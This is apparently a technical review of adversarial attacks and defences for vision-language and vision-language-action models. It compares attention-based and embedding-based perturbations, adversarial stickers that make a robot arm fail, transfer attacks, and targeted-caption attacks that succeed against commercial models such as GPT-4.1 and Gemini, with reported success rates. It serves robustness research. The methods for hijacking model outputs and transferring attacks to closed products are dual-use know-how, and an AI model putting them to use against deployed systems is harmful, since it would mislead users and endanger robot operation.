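Kim and colleagues optimise VEV-UAP, their universal perturbation, on the image encoder alone. They compared the language model's attention maps for clean and attacked images in five VLMs: LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. The maps for attacked images look blurred. Tokens that had received strong attention often lose it, and others that had received little gain it. The attention between words also changes, although the attack alters only the image. They show these changes only in figures and do not state how many images they used. They report numbers for hidden states and answers, but not for attention.

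*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that control a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. The attack, EDPA, optimises a sticker of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, using two losses on embeddings. One makes the image's patch tokens differ from their clean versions, and the other changes how similar those tokens are to the words of the instruction.

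The researchers then mapped the attention from words to image patches in OpenVLA's first and last layers, averaging over all heads in each layer. On clean images, the attention goes to the robot arm and other important objects. With the EDPA sticker in a corner, most of the attention in both layers goes to the sticker. This evidence is also pictures, and the first-layer picture covers three sampled words.

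The control, a sticker of random noise, left attention largely stable but still made the robot fail more often. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the failure rate was 25% without a sticker, 47% with noise and 100% with EDPA. The noise may have raised the failure rate by covering something the robot needed to see, or averaging attention over heads may have hidden a change in a few of them.

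In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) present the Feature Guidance Attack (FGA), which moves an image's features away from those of the correct text or answer and towards the nearest wrong one. In a few pictures, ALBEF's heatmap for a phrase no longer marks the right object after the attack. They also measured the effect on RefCOCO+, a test in which a model must find the object that a phrase describes. At ε = 2/255, ALBEF's accuracy on the three parts of the test fell from 58.4% to 36.5%, from 65.9% to 42.2%, and from 46.3% to 29.3%.

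With the attack restricted to a sticker covering 2% of the image, localisation accuracy hardly changed, at 55.9%, 64.2% and 45.3%. But a sticker of the same size reduced ALBEF's accuracy from 79.9% to 5.2% on visual entailment, where the model judges whether an image supports a statement. The attack uses a different objective for each task, so the stickers differed. Still, how easily an attacker can disturb localisation is a poor guide to how easily the same attacker can produce wrong answers.

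### Heatmaps, attention weights and causes

The FGA pictures show Grad-CAM heatmaps, not attention weights. For a transformer such as ALBEF, Grad-CAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, as JMTFA's relevance scores do. Suppose the attention weight from a word to an image patch is 0.3, and an attack reduces its gradient from 1 to 0.1. The heatmap value falls from 0.3 to 0.03, although the attention weight has not changed. An attack that changes the output will usually change the gradients, so some change in the heatmap is expected.

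The RefCOCO+ scores have the same limitation. ALBEF's usual method for this test, which Li and colleagues introduced with the model, ranks candidate boxes by a Grad-CAM heatmap. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how often the heatmap marks the wrong object, not where the attention went.

Kim and colleagues and the EDPA study both show attention weights, but a change in these weights doesn't prove that it caused the failure. The blur after VEV-UAP could be a result of lost content. Suppose a word has scores of 3, 1 and 1 for three image tokens, which gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If an attack makes the tokens identical, their scores become equal and each gets a third of the attention. Restoring the original weights would not help, because any weighted average of identical values is the same. In Kim and colleagues' pictures, the encoder's value vectors look alike for different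 images after the attack, which makes some loss of this kind plausible.

The order of events in the first layer is clearer for EDPA, because the sticker must change the image embeddings before it can change attention. Like any attack on the image alone, it can redirect the words' attention in that layer only through the keys of the image tokens. But the altered tokens also supply new values, and the attention maps do not show whether the keys or the values caused the harm.

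In later layers and later words of an answer, the error can also come before the change in attention. A model that has already written "grapes" about a picture of a skier may attend to different patches because it is continuing a sentence about grapes.

### Training that protects only embeddings

Changing how a model handles attention and then attacking it again gives stronger evidence than a picture of its attention map. The natural baseline is adversarial training (training on attacked images) with a loss that covers only embeddings, not attention. TeCoA trains CLIP's encoder to match attacked images with the correct text. FARE trains it to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean image.

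Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's encoder with a loss much like FARE's to protect its embeddings from stickers. The average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 66%. With the noise sticker it fell from 47% to 27%, about the same as the retrained model's failure rate without a sticker. Retraining raised the failure rate on clean images by less than two percentage points.

The paper shows attention maps only for the original model. Maps from the retrained model would show whether attention returns to the arm when the embeddings are protected. It is also unclear whether the researchers optimised new stickers against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who adapts to the defence could do more damage than reported.

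### Subtracting attention to function words

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, change the cross-attention between text and image. They suspect that function words such as "the" and "of" are an easy target for attackers because they carry little meaning and occur in most captions. Their defence, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), runs a second cross-attention step in which only the function words and the text's class token attend to the image, then subtracts the result from the normal output.

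FDA computes this subtraction twice, first with the softmax spreading each function word's attention over the image patches, then with it spreading each patch's attention over the words. For each number in the output, the model keeps the smaller of the two results. FDA therefore changes attention's output rather than restoring a clean attention map. Tian and colleagues apply it to half of the heads in the first one or two fusion layers and fine-tune the model without attacked images.

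FDA was tested on image-text retrieval against white-box attacks that push an image towards a wrong caption. The attacker could compute gradients through the defence. A second, masked version of the attack, designed to evade FDA, also removed the function words from the target text. The table gives averages over both search directions on Flickr30K at ε = 2/255. Each cell lists three percentages in order: how often the right match ranked first on clean data, the success rate of the standard attack (APGD), and the success rate of the masked attack.

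| Defence | ALBEF | TCL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 / 14.8 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 68.1 / 63.7 | 92.3 / 61.7 / 47.3 |
| TeCoA | 86.3 / 18.4 / 67.2 | 86.3 / 68.6 / 53.0 | 84.2 / 53.6 / 42.9 |
| FARE | 86.3 / 16.9 / 68.0 | 85.0 / 64.4 / 54.4 | 83.7 / 62.3 / 50.8 |
| FDA | 90.6 / 12.5 / 55.0 | 89.1 / 46.4 / 63.0 | 91.7 / 16.4 / 38.0 |

FDA reduces clean performance by less than one point. Because an attacker can choose the stronger of the two attacks, results under the standard attack alone overstate its protection on BLIP. When the attacker uses whichever attack is stronger, FDA lowers the success rate from 62.4% to 55.0% on ALBEF, from 68.1% to 63.0% on TCL and from 61.7% to 38.0% on BLIP. It improves on the better of TeCoA and FARE by about 12 points on ALBEF, 1 on TCL and 16 on BLIP. At 4/255, the masked attack succeeded more often on TCL with FDA (82.0%) than without any defence (77.4%).

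TeCoA and FARE were also weaker here than they could have been. To keep clean performance high, Tian and colleagues trained them for one to four epochs against perturbations of only 1/255, then attacked them at 2/255 and 4/255. The comparison shows that FDA offers a better trade-off with little loss of clean performance, but it doesn't show that FDA beats full-strength adversarial training.

In the paper's main comparison, adding FDA to TeCoA or FARE helps only slightly against untargeted attacks. Adding it to FARE lowered the success rate of APGD at 2/255 from 48.2% to 48.0% on ALBEF and from 53.6% to 49.5% on BLIP. These attacks may be too weak to test a defence fully. Without a defence, APGD succeeded on 68.1% of ALBEF's cases, whereas FGA, with the same budget and dataset, left ALBEF ranking the right match first less than 1% of the time.

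On RefCOCO+, FDA reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by over 90%, but those attacks had succeeded in at most 12% of cases without it. ALBEF's clean accuracy changed by at most one point on each part of the test.

The results are more convincing than the explanation that function words help the attacker. On undefended ALBEF, removing these words from the target text made the attack four times as successful, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Subtracting attention to adjectives instead still reduced attack success on ALBEF by 15.1% in relative terms, compared with 23.1% for function words. When Tian and colleagues applied FDA to the other half of the heads, in all layers, the model became less robust. Some of FDA's benefit may therefore come from fine-tuning with attention subtracted in the right place, regardless of which words are chosen.

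Their attention visualizations use Grad-CAM and show the heatmap for "her" moving to the wrong person under attack. They do not measure how much FDA restores the attention weights.

### Training attention to stay the same

AGH-MAT, from *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, aims more directly at repairing attention. In experiments on models such as CLIP, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that attacks shifted attention between image and text and distorted self-attention within each. They train the model on attacked images and texts, with a separate module for each disturbance.

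The first module aligns text-to-image and image-to-text attention for attacked examples with that for clean ones. The original model constrains the retraining so that the new model keeps its general abilities. The second module combines features from shallow and deep layers into one attention map that is consistent across the image. Chen and colleagues report superior performance on 15 datasets, including zero-shot tests on data outside the training distribution.

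This result alone does not show how much repairing attention helps beyond adversarial training in general. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same attacked examples twice, once with only FARE's embedding loss and once with the attention terms added. The defence should also be tested against an attacker who knows it and tries to change the answer while keeping the aligned maps close to their clean values.

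Even that comparison would not completely separate attention from embeddings in CLIP. CLIP has no cross-attention, so a text-guided attention map has to be calculated outside the normal model, commonly by comparing each patch token p with the text embedding t. The map then depends on p·t. A loss that keeps the map fixed therefore protects each patch token in the direction of t, which makes it a partial embedding loss. A defence that uses it might succeed because it protects the patch tokens, whatever happens to the attention weights inside the encoder.

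### Limiting attention to a sticker

Yuan and colleagues changed the attention formula in their segmentation models, which process no text, after finding that global attention spreads a sticker's influence across the image. Two further comparisons support this finding. The overlap between the output and the attacker's chosen labels was 7.0% for a convolutional network and 40.4% for a similar network with a global attention step. It was only 9.6% for PoolFormer, which resembles a transformer but replaces attention with pooling over nearby positions.

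Their defence, the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM), puts a ceiling T on every attention weight. For N positions, it replaces each score s with

s′ = ½ · (s/(1 + |s|) + 1) · log((N − 1)T/(1 − T))

The new scores always lie between zero and the logarithm, which is about 4.43 with 197 positions and T = 0.3, the value Yuan and colleagues chose. Even if one position has this maximum score and all others have zero, the softmax gives it a weight of exactly 0.3. RAM also sets a random half of the attention weights to zero, both in training and in use.

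The next table shows results on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, with a sticker of 150 × 150 pixels. Clean overlap measures how well the output matches the true labels, so higher is better. Attacked overlap measures how well the output matches the attacker's labels, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Clean, standard | Clean, RAM | Attacked, standard | Attacked, RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with global attention | 42.06 | 42.04 | 40.42 | 14.59 |
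| ViT | 49.66 | 49.11 | 70.41 | 53.76 |
| DeiT | 45.37 | 44.65 | 79.16 | 51.70 |
| Swin | 47.56 | 46.81 | 22.75 | 14.31 |

The ceiling causes most of the drop in overlap. On SegFormer, another transformer, the ceiling alone lowered the overlap under attack from 49.3% to 34.1%, randomly omitting weights alone lowered it to 46.8%, and both together lowered it to 33.7%.

Among these defences, RAM gives the best evidence that some of the damage comes through attention, because it limits the attention weights directly and clean performance hardly changes. But the models also learn new values when they train with the limit. The formula, s/(1 + |s|), also flattens large scores. Its slope at a score of 9 is a hundredth of its slope at zero, so a gradient-based attack may miss changes that would still work.

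The ceiling also applies to each token separately, not to the sticker as a whole. If a sticker covers 10 of 1,000 tokens, and those 10 have the highest possible score while the rest have zero, the sticker still receives about 81% of the attention. A sticker of 150 × 150 pixels covers dozens of ordinary ViT patches, which may be one reason much of the damage to ViT and DeiT remains.

The figures above come from DAG, an attack without an attention term. Yuan and colleagues' ten attacks also include Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, which target attention, and EOT, which averages over random changes and so is suited to attacking a defence that makes random choices. They compare RAM with two other changes to the attention formula, so they don't show whether it does better than training methods such as TeCoA or FARE. They also note that earlier work found global attention more robust than local attention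 in classifiers when perturbations covered the whole image. RAM's success against stickers is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the faint perturbations used in most attacks on VLMs.

### The swap test

A direct test would swap the attention maps between two runs of the same model, so that the attacked image runs with the clean image's maps and the clean image runs with the attacked image's maps. None of the attack and defence studies discussed so far reports this test. Lovisotto and colleagues came closest. They recovered most of the lost precision in DETR by restoring one clean token, but this restored the token's key and value together.

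The two runs have four possible outcomes:

| Clean maps repair the attacked answer | Attacked maps break the clean answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The changed attention is enough to cause the failure, and the failure depends on it |
| Yes | No | The failure needs changed attention and changed content together |
| No | Yes | Changed attention is enough, but so is changed content |
| No | No | The changed attention mostly accompanies the failure |

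A small example shows how the second and third outcomes differ. Suppose an object's token has a value of 10 and a weight of 0.9, and all other values are zero, so the output is 9. An attack reduces the value to 4 and the weight to 0.3, so the output falls to 1.2. Restoring the clean weight for the attacked image raises the output to 3.6, and inserting the attacked weight for the clean image lowers it to 3. If a correct answer requires an output of at least 2.5, both mixed runs succeed, so the failure requires both changes. If it requires at least 5, both mixed runs fail, so either change alone is enough to cause the failure.

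The second outcome is the most favourable for a combined attack, because neither change alone is enough for the attack to succeed. Under the third, the attack already succeeds with the first loss, so adding a second would help little.

Replacing the maps in every layer at once also removes changes in attention that merely result from damaged content in earlier layers, so one should repeat the test layer by layer. In a language model, comparing the first word of the answer is simplest, since later words depend on what the model has already written. The clean image also needs a control run with maps from an unrelated clean image. If those maps break the answer as often as the attacked maps do, the attacked maps may do harm simply because they do not fit the image.

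Silva and colleagues' three variants would suit the test because they differ only in the loss. If their combined attack works by damaging attention and content together, it should produce the second outcome more often than the attack on embeddings alone.

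## Whether the damage carries over to other models

The white-box attacks described so far fit each perturbation to the weights of one model. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses that model only as the source of the perturbation and applies it to a different target model.

For a small step, an attack's success on another model depends on how well the gradients of the source and target models agree. Suppose the source's loss has the gradient (3, −1) for two pixels. With ε = 1, the best step is (1, −1), which raises that loss by 4. If the target's gradient is (2, 1), the same step raises its loss by only 1. If it is (1, 2), the step lowers the target's loss by 1. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* to explain why attacks lose strength on models of a different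 design.

Damage from an attention loss may be particularly hard to transfer, because the attention maps of different models need not correspond. A ViT with 32 × 32-pixel patches has a quarter as many patch tokens as one with 16 × 16-pixel patches. A head that links the parts of an object in one model may have no counterpart in another. An attack that moves the source model's attention away from its clean map could therefore leave the target model's attention intact.

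### Attention losses on unseen models

Silva and colleagues created perturbations on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and tested them on ALBEF, the similar model TCL, and a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The table gives percentage success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K, first for finding an image's caption and then for finding a caption's image.

| Target | Attention | Embedding | Both | Co-Attack | SGA |
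|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 2.61 / 5.29 | 2.92 / 5.05 | 2.40 / 5.10 | 2.50 / 5.80 | 3.86 / 7.69 |
| TCL | 5.42 / 10.55 | 5.63 / 10.59 | 5.53 / 10.76 | 5.27 / 9.12 | 6.43 / 10.93 |
| Convolutional CLIP | 6.13 / 8.30 | 6.64 / 8.75 | 6.39 / 8.58 | 7.66 / 9.37 | 11.24 / 15.68 |

The combined attack was the best of the three variants in one of the six comparisons, the worst in one and in between in four. The variants never differ by more than about half a percentage point, or roughly five images in Flickr30K's usual test set of 1,000. The combined attack succeeded on 99% of images on the source model, but so little damage remains after transfer that the experiment can hardly show which target is better. It gives no sign that adding attention helps.

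SGA did better than all three variants in every comparison. Silva and colleagues attribute this to SGA's ability to change the text as well as the image. Yu and colleagues' results cast doubt on that explanation, because replacing a single word and leaving the image alone misled the convolutional CLIP on 30.63% of images. If SGA had also changed the text in Silva and colleagues' test, one would expect a rate well above 11.24%. The SGA scores may therefore come from altered images paired with the original captions. SGA would still have used the captions to guide its changes to the images, which could explain its lead, as could its use of altered copies of the data.

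Attention Hijacking, which makes a model's answer depend on the image instead of the question, also transfers poorly. Wang and colleagues created attack images on InternVL-2.5 and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. They suggest that the weak results could be partly due to differences in how these models distribute attention and in their encoders, projectors and language models. But the three baselines, which have no attention term, transferred poorly too. All four attacks try to make the model produce one exact sentence, which is much harder to achieve on an unseen model than a wrong answer of any kind.

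A-SAGE, the attack on image classifiers, gives some evidence that an attention loss can help, since its attention term raised success on models that were not used to create the perturbation. The results might differ because A-SAGE's term spreads attention evenly, which means the same thing in every transformer, whereas Silva and colleagues' loss moves attention away from one model's particular map. However, A-SAGE's term also raised success on convolutional networks, which have no attention maps to disturb, so the gain there must come from perturbing features more effectively.

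LAMP has high success rates on unseen models, but its ablations cover only the source model, so they do not show whether its attention terms help the attack transfer.

### Leaving attention out of the gradient

An older method, Pay No Attention (PNA), improves transfer between ViTs by treating the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient. This drops the weight path, the term (dA)XW in the product rule. The attacked image still changes the weights when it passes through the model, but the optimiser does not use this effect.

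If dropping the gradient through the attention weights (the weight path) helps the attack transfer, those weights presumably carry much of what is specific to the source model. This is surprising because Lovisotto and colleagues found that the weight path is about 20 times smaller than the value path in the early layers. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so if the value path contributes 1 and the weight path −0.05, dropping the weight path changes nothing. It matters only where the value path is also close to zero, for instance where it contributes 0.03. But the weight path is larger in the last layers, and the effect of dropping it from every layer accumulates in the gradient that reaches the pixels.

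PNA and an attention loss cannot both act on the same layer, because PNA treats the layer's attention weights as constants, and a loss on constants has no gradient. An attacker could compute an attention loss in the last layer and apply PNA to the earlier ones. This would test whether the loss itself transfers badly or whether the gradient becomes too specific to the source model as it propagates back to the pixels. Silva and colleagues describe PNA in their review of earlier work but do not include it in their transfer test.

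PNA is paired with PatchOut, which uses a random subset of the image patches at each step so that the perturbation depends less on any particular combination of patches. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), a later method, keeps the gradient through attention but reduces its variation across tokens. If one token's gradient is ten times as large as the others', that token dominates the update, and its extreme value may be specific to the source model. Self-Ensemble, another attack for ViTs, relies less on any one part of the source model by applying a shared classifier to the class token of every layer and attacking all the resulting predictions.

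Yu and colleagues' DeBias-Attack (2026) follows a similar idea to PNA and TGR but makes no assumption about which part of the model causes the problem. The researchers first optimised perturbations on random noise and on the average of all images in a dataset, neither of which shows anything recognisable. These perturbations still misled the source model, CLIP with a ViT encoder, when added to real photographs. They lost much more of their strength on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations optimised on the photographs did, but kept more of it on the convolutional CLIP. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of any perturbation exploits the source model's tendencies, regardless of the image.

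DeBias-Attack estimates this part from the nearly empty average image and removes most of it from the gradient. With ALBEF as the source model, an image perturbation budget of 8/255 and one replaced word, it misled the ViT version of CLIP on 70.06% of images in text retrieval. GLEAM, the best competing attack, reached 66.92%, and SGA reached 37.05%. Replacing a word without changing the image succeeded on 29.61%, so these rates do not measure the effect of the image perturbation alone.

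An attack can benefit from the source model's tendencies when the target model is closely related. With TCL as the source and ALBEF as the target, DeBias-Attack reached 93.43%, while SA-AET, which lacks DeBias-Attack's correction, reached 98.73%. When the models' roles were swapped, DeBias-Attack was slightly ahead. These results don't show that attention is the cause, because the correction applies to the whole gradient.

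### Attacks made on robust encoders

The choice of source model can matter far more than these changes to the gradient. Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack, their cosine-based attack on patch tokens, on the original CLIP encoder and its two adversarially trained versions, TeCoA and FARE. They then tested the attacked images on LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of these encoders and on three VLMs with other encoders. The budget was 8/255 for transfer between the CLIP versions and 16/255 for transfer to the other models. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO captions.

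| Source encoder | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP had little effect on the robust encoders, on mPLUG-Owl2 or on Qwen-VL. (One score under attack, 92.2, is higher than the clean 88.3. This is possible because Mei and colleagues used all images for the clean score but only 500 for the attacks.) On MiniGPT-4, switching the source from CLIP to FARE lowered CIDEr from 55.2 to 8.9, with the same loss and budget. FARE's advantage was smaller on the other two models, where images made on it lowered the clean score by 33% and 27%.

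Mei and colleagues explain that faint, superficial noise has little effect on a robust encoder, so an attack on it has to disturb the image's meaning, which also affects other models. They measured how far the patch tokens moved during the attack. Perturbations made on FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while those made on CLIP barely moved FARE's. This result fits their explanation but covers only one pair of encoders.

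In their results for FARE, attacking the FARE encoder directly left LLaVA with a score of 48.6, while images made on TeCoA lowered it to 25.1. A direct attack on an encoder's embeddings is therefore not always the most harmful one, even for that encoder. Either the search stopped at a poor solution or the perturbation from TeCoA changed the embeddings in a more damaging direction. An attention loss might help an embedding attack in the same two ways, by improving the search or the direction, so a robust source encoder could provide some of that benefit without an attention loss. It is an open question whether an attention loss would transfer better from a robust encoder.

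### Attention as a guide to where to perturb

Attention can also help an attacker who doesn't try to change it. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) use an open model's attention map to decide which regions of an image to perturb and in what order. The map comes from the clean image and stays fixed during their attack, SAGA. The attack's only loss pulls the image's embedding towards that of a text the attacker chose.

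To justify this use of the map, they made a small change to one region of an image at a time and measured the effect on the attack's loss. Changes to regions with more attention tended to have a larger effect. The correlation was positive in most layers of the three open models they examined, and strongest in layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which became the source of SAGA's maps. The 1,000 measurements came from only 10 images and five target texts, so they give little evidence of how much the relationship varies between images.

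SAGA moves from the most attended regions to less attended ones because attacking a region can shift attention elsewhere. Suppose three regions have attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an attack lowers the first region's attention to 0.2 without changing the scores of the other two, the softmax raises their attention to 0.48 and 0.32, in proportion to their original attention. On Qwen3-VL-8B, patches in the second-most attended tenth of the image gained 2.47 times as much attention as those in the least attended 80%. The proportional rule correctly predicts that the more attended patches gain more, but it underestimates the ratio at about 1.6.

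Kwak and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.409 between the predicted and measured changes. They say it compares average changes outside the attacked region, but those averages should agree exactly, because attention sums to one and any attention that leaves the region must move outside it. The figure must therefore come from a somewhat different calculation, and it is weak support for the rule. It also concerns where attention goes, not how sensitive the loss is to each region.

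### Tests on commercial models

Kwak and colleagues compared SAGA with M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which also align embeddings but choose regions at random. All three used the same CLIP models as sources and a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images. The target texts described unrelated pictures. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, rated how closely each caption of an attacked image matched the target text, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. These are the success rates in per cent on five closed models:

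| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36 | 35 | 52 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 22 | 25 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 62 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 36 | 42 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44 | 45 | 59 |

SAGA beat the better of the two competitors by 6 to 16 points on these models and by 2 to 7 points on five open ones. It also altered the images slightly less on average.

On Gemini-2.5-Flash, SAGA gets most of its improvement over M-Attack without the attention map. When Kwak and colleagues kept SAGA's schedule but chose the regions at random, the attack succeeded on 47.2% of images, 11 points more than M-Attack. Choosing the most attended regions raised the rate to 51.8%, and choosing the least attended gave 46.2%. On Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, the rates were 64.8% for the most attended regions, 62.9% for random ones and 60.5% for the least attended. Attention therefore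 helps in choosing regions, but dividing the attack into stages that each work on a limited area seems to matter more.

Concentrating on the single most attended region lowered the average success rate on four models from 49% to 35%, below the 39% that M-Attack averaged on the same models with random regions.

The comparison on GPT-5 mini is unreliable. Kwak and colleagues report a success rate for M-Attack of 24% at a threshold of 0.3 but 35% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold cannot turn successes into failures, so at least one of these figures is wrong. FOA-Attack has the same problem, with 34% at the looser threshold and 36% at the stricter one.

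Success rates also depend heavily on the setup. The title of the paper that introduced M-Attack reports a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, compared with 57% in Kwak and colleagues' test on GPT-4.1. The rates also may not apply to later versions of the same products. All three attacks were less successful on Gemini-3-Pro-Preview than on Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and smaller model. The newer model may be more robust, or it may just process images differently.

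Closed models return text but not attention weights, so a wrong caption from Gemini or GPT-4.1 does not show whether the attack disturbed the model's attention. Kwak and colleagues show attention moving between regions during an attack, but only in maps from an open model. They could have measured attention on the five open targets and checked whether it changed more in successful attacks than in failed ones.
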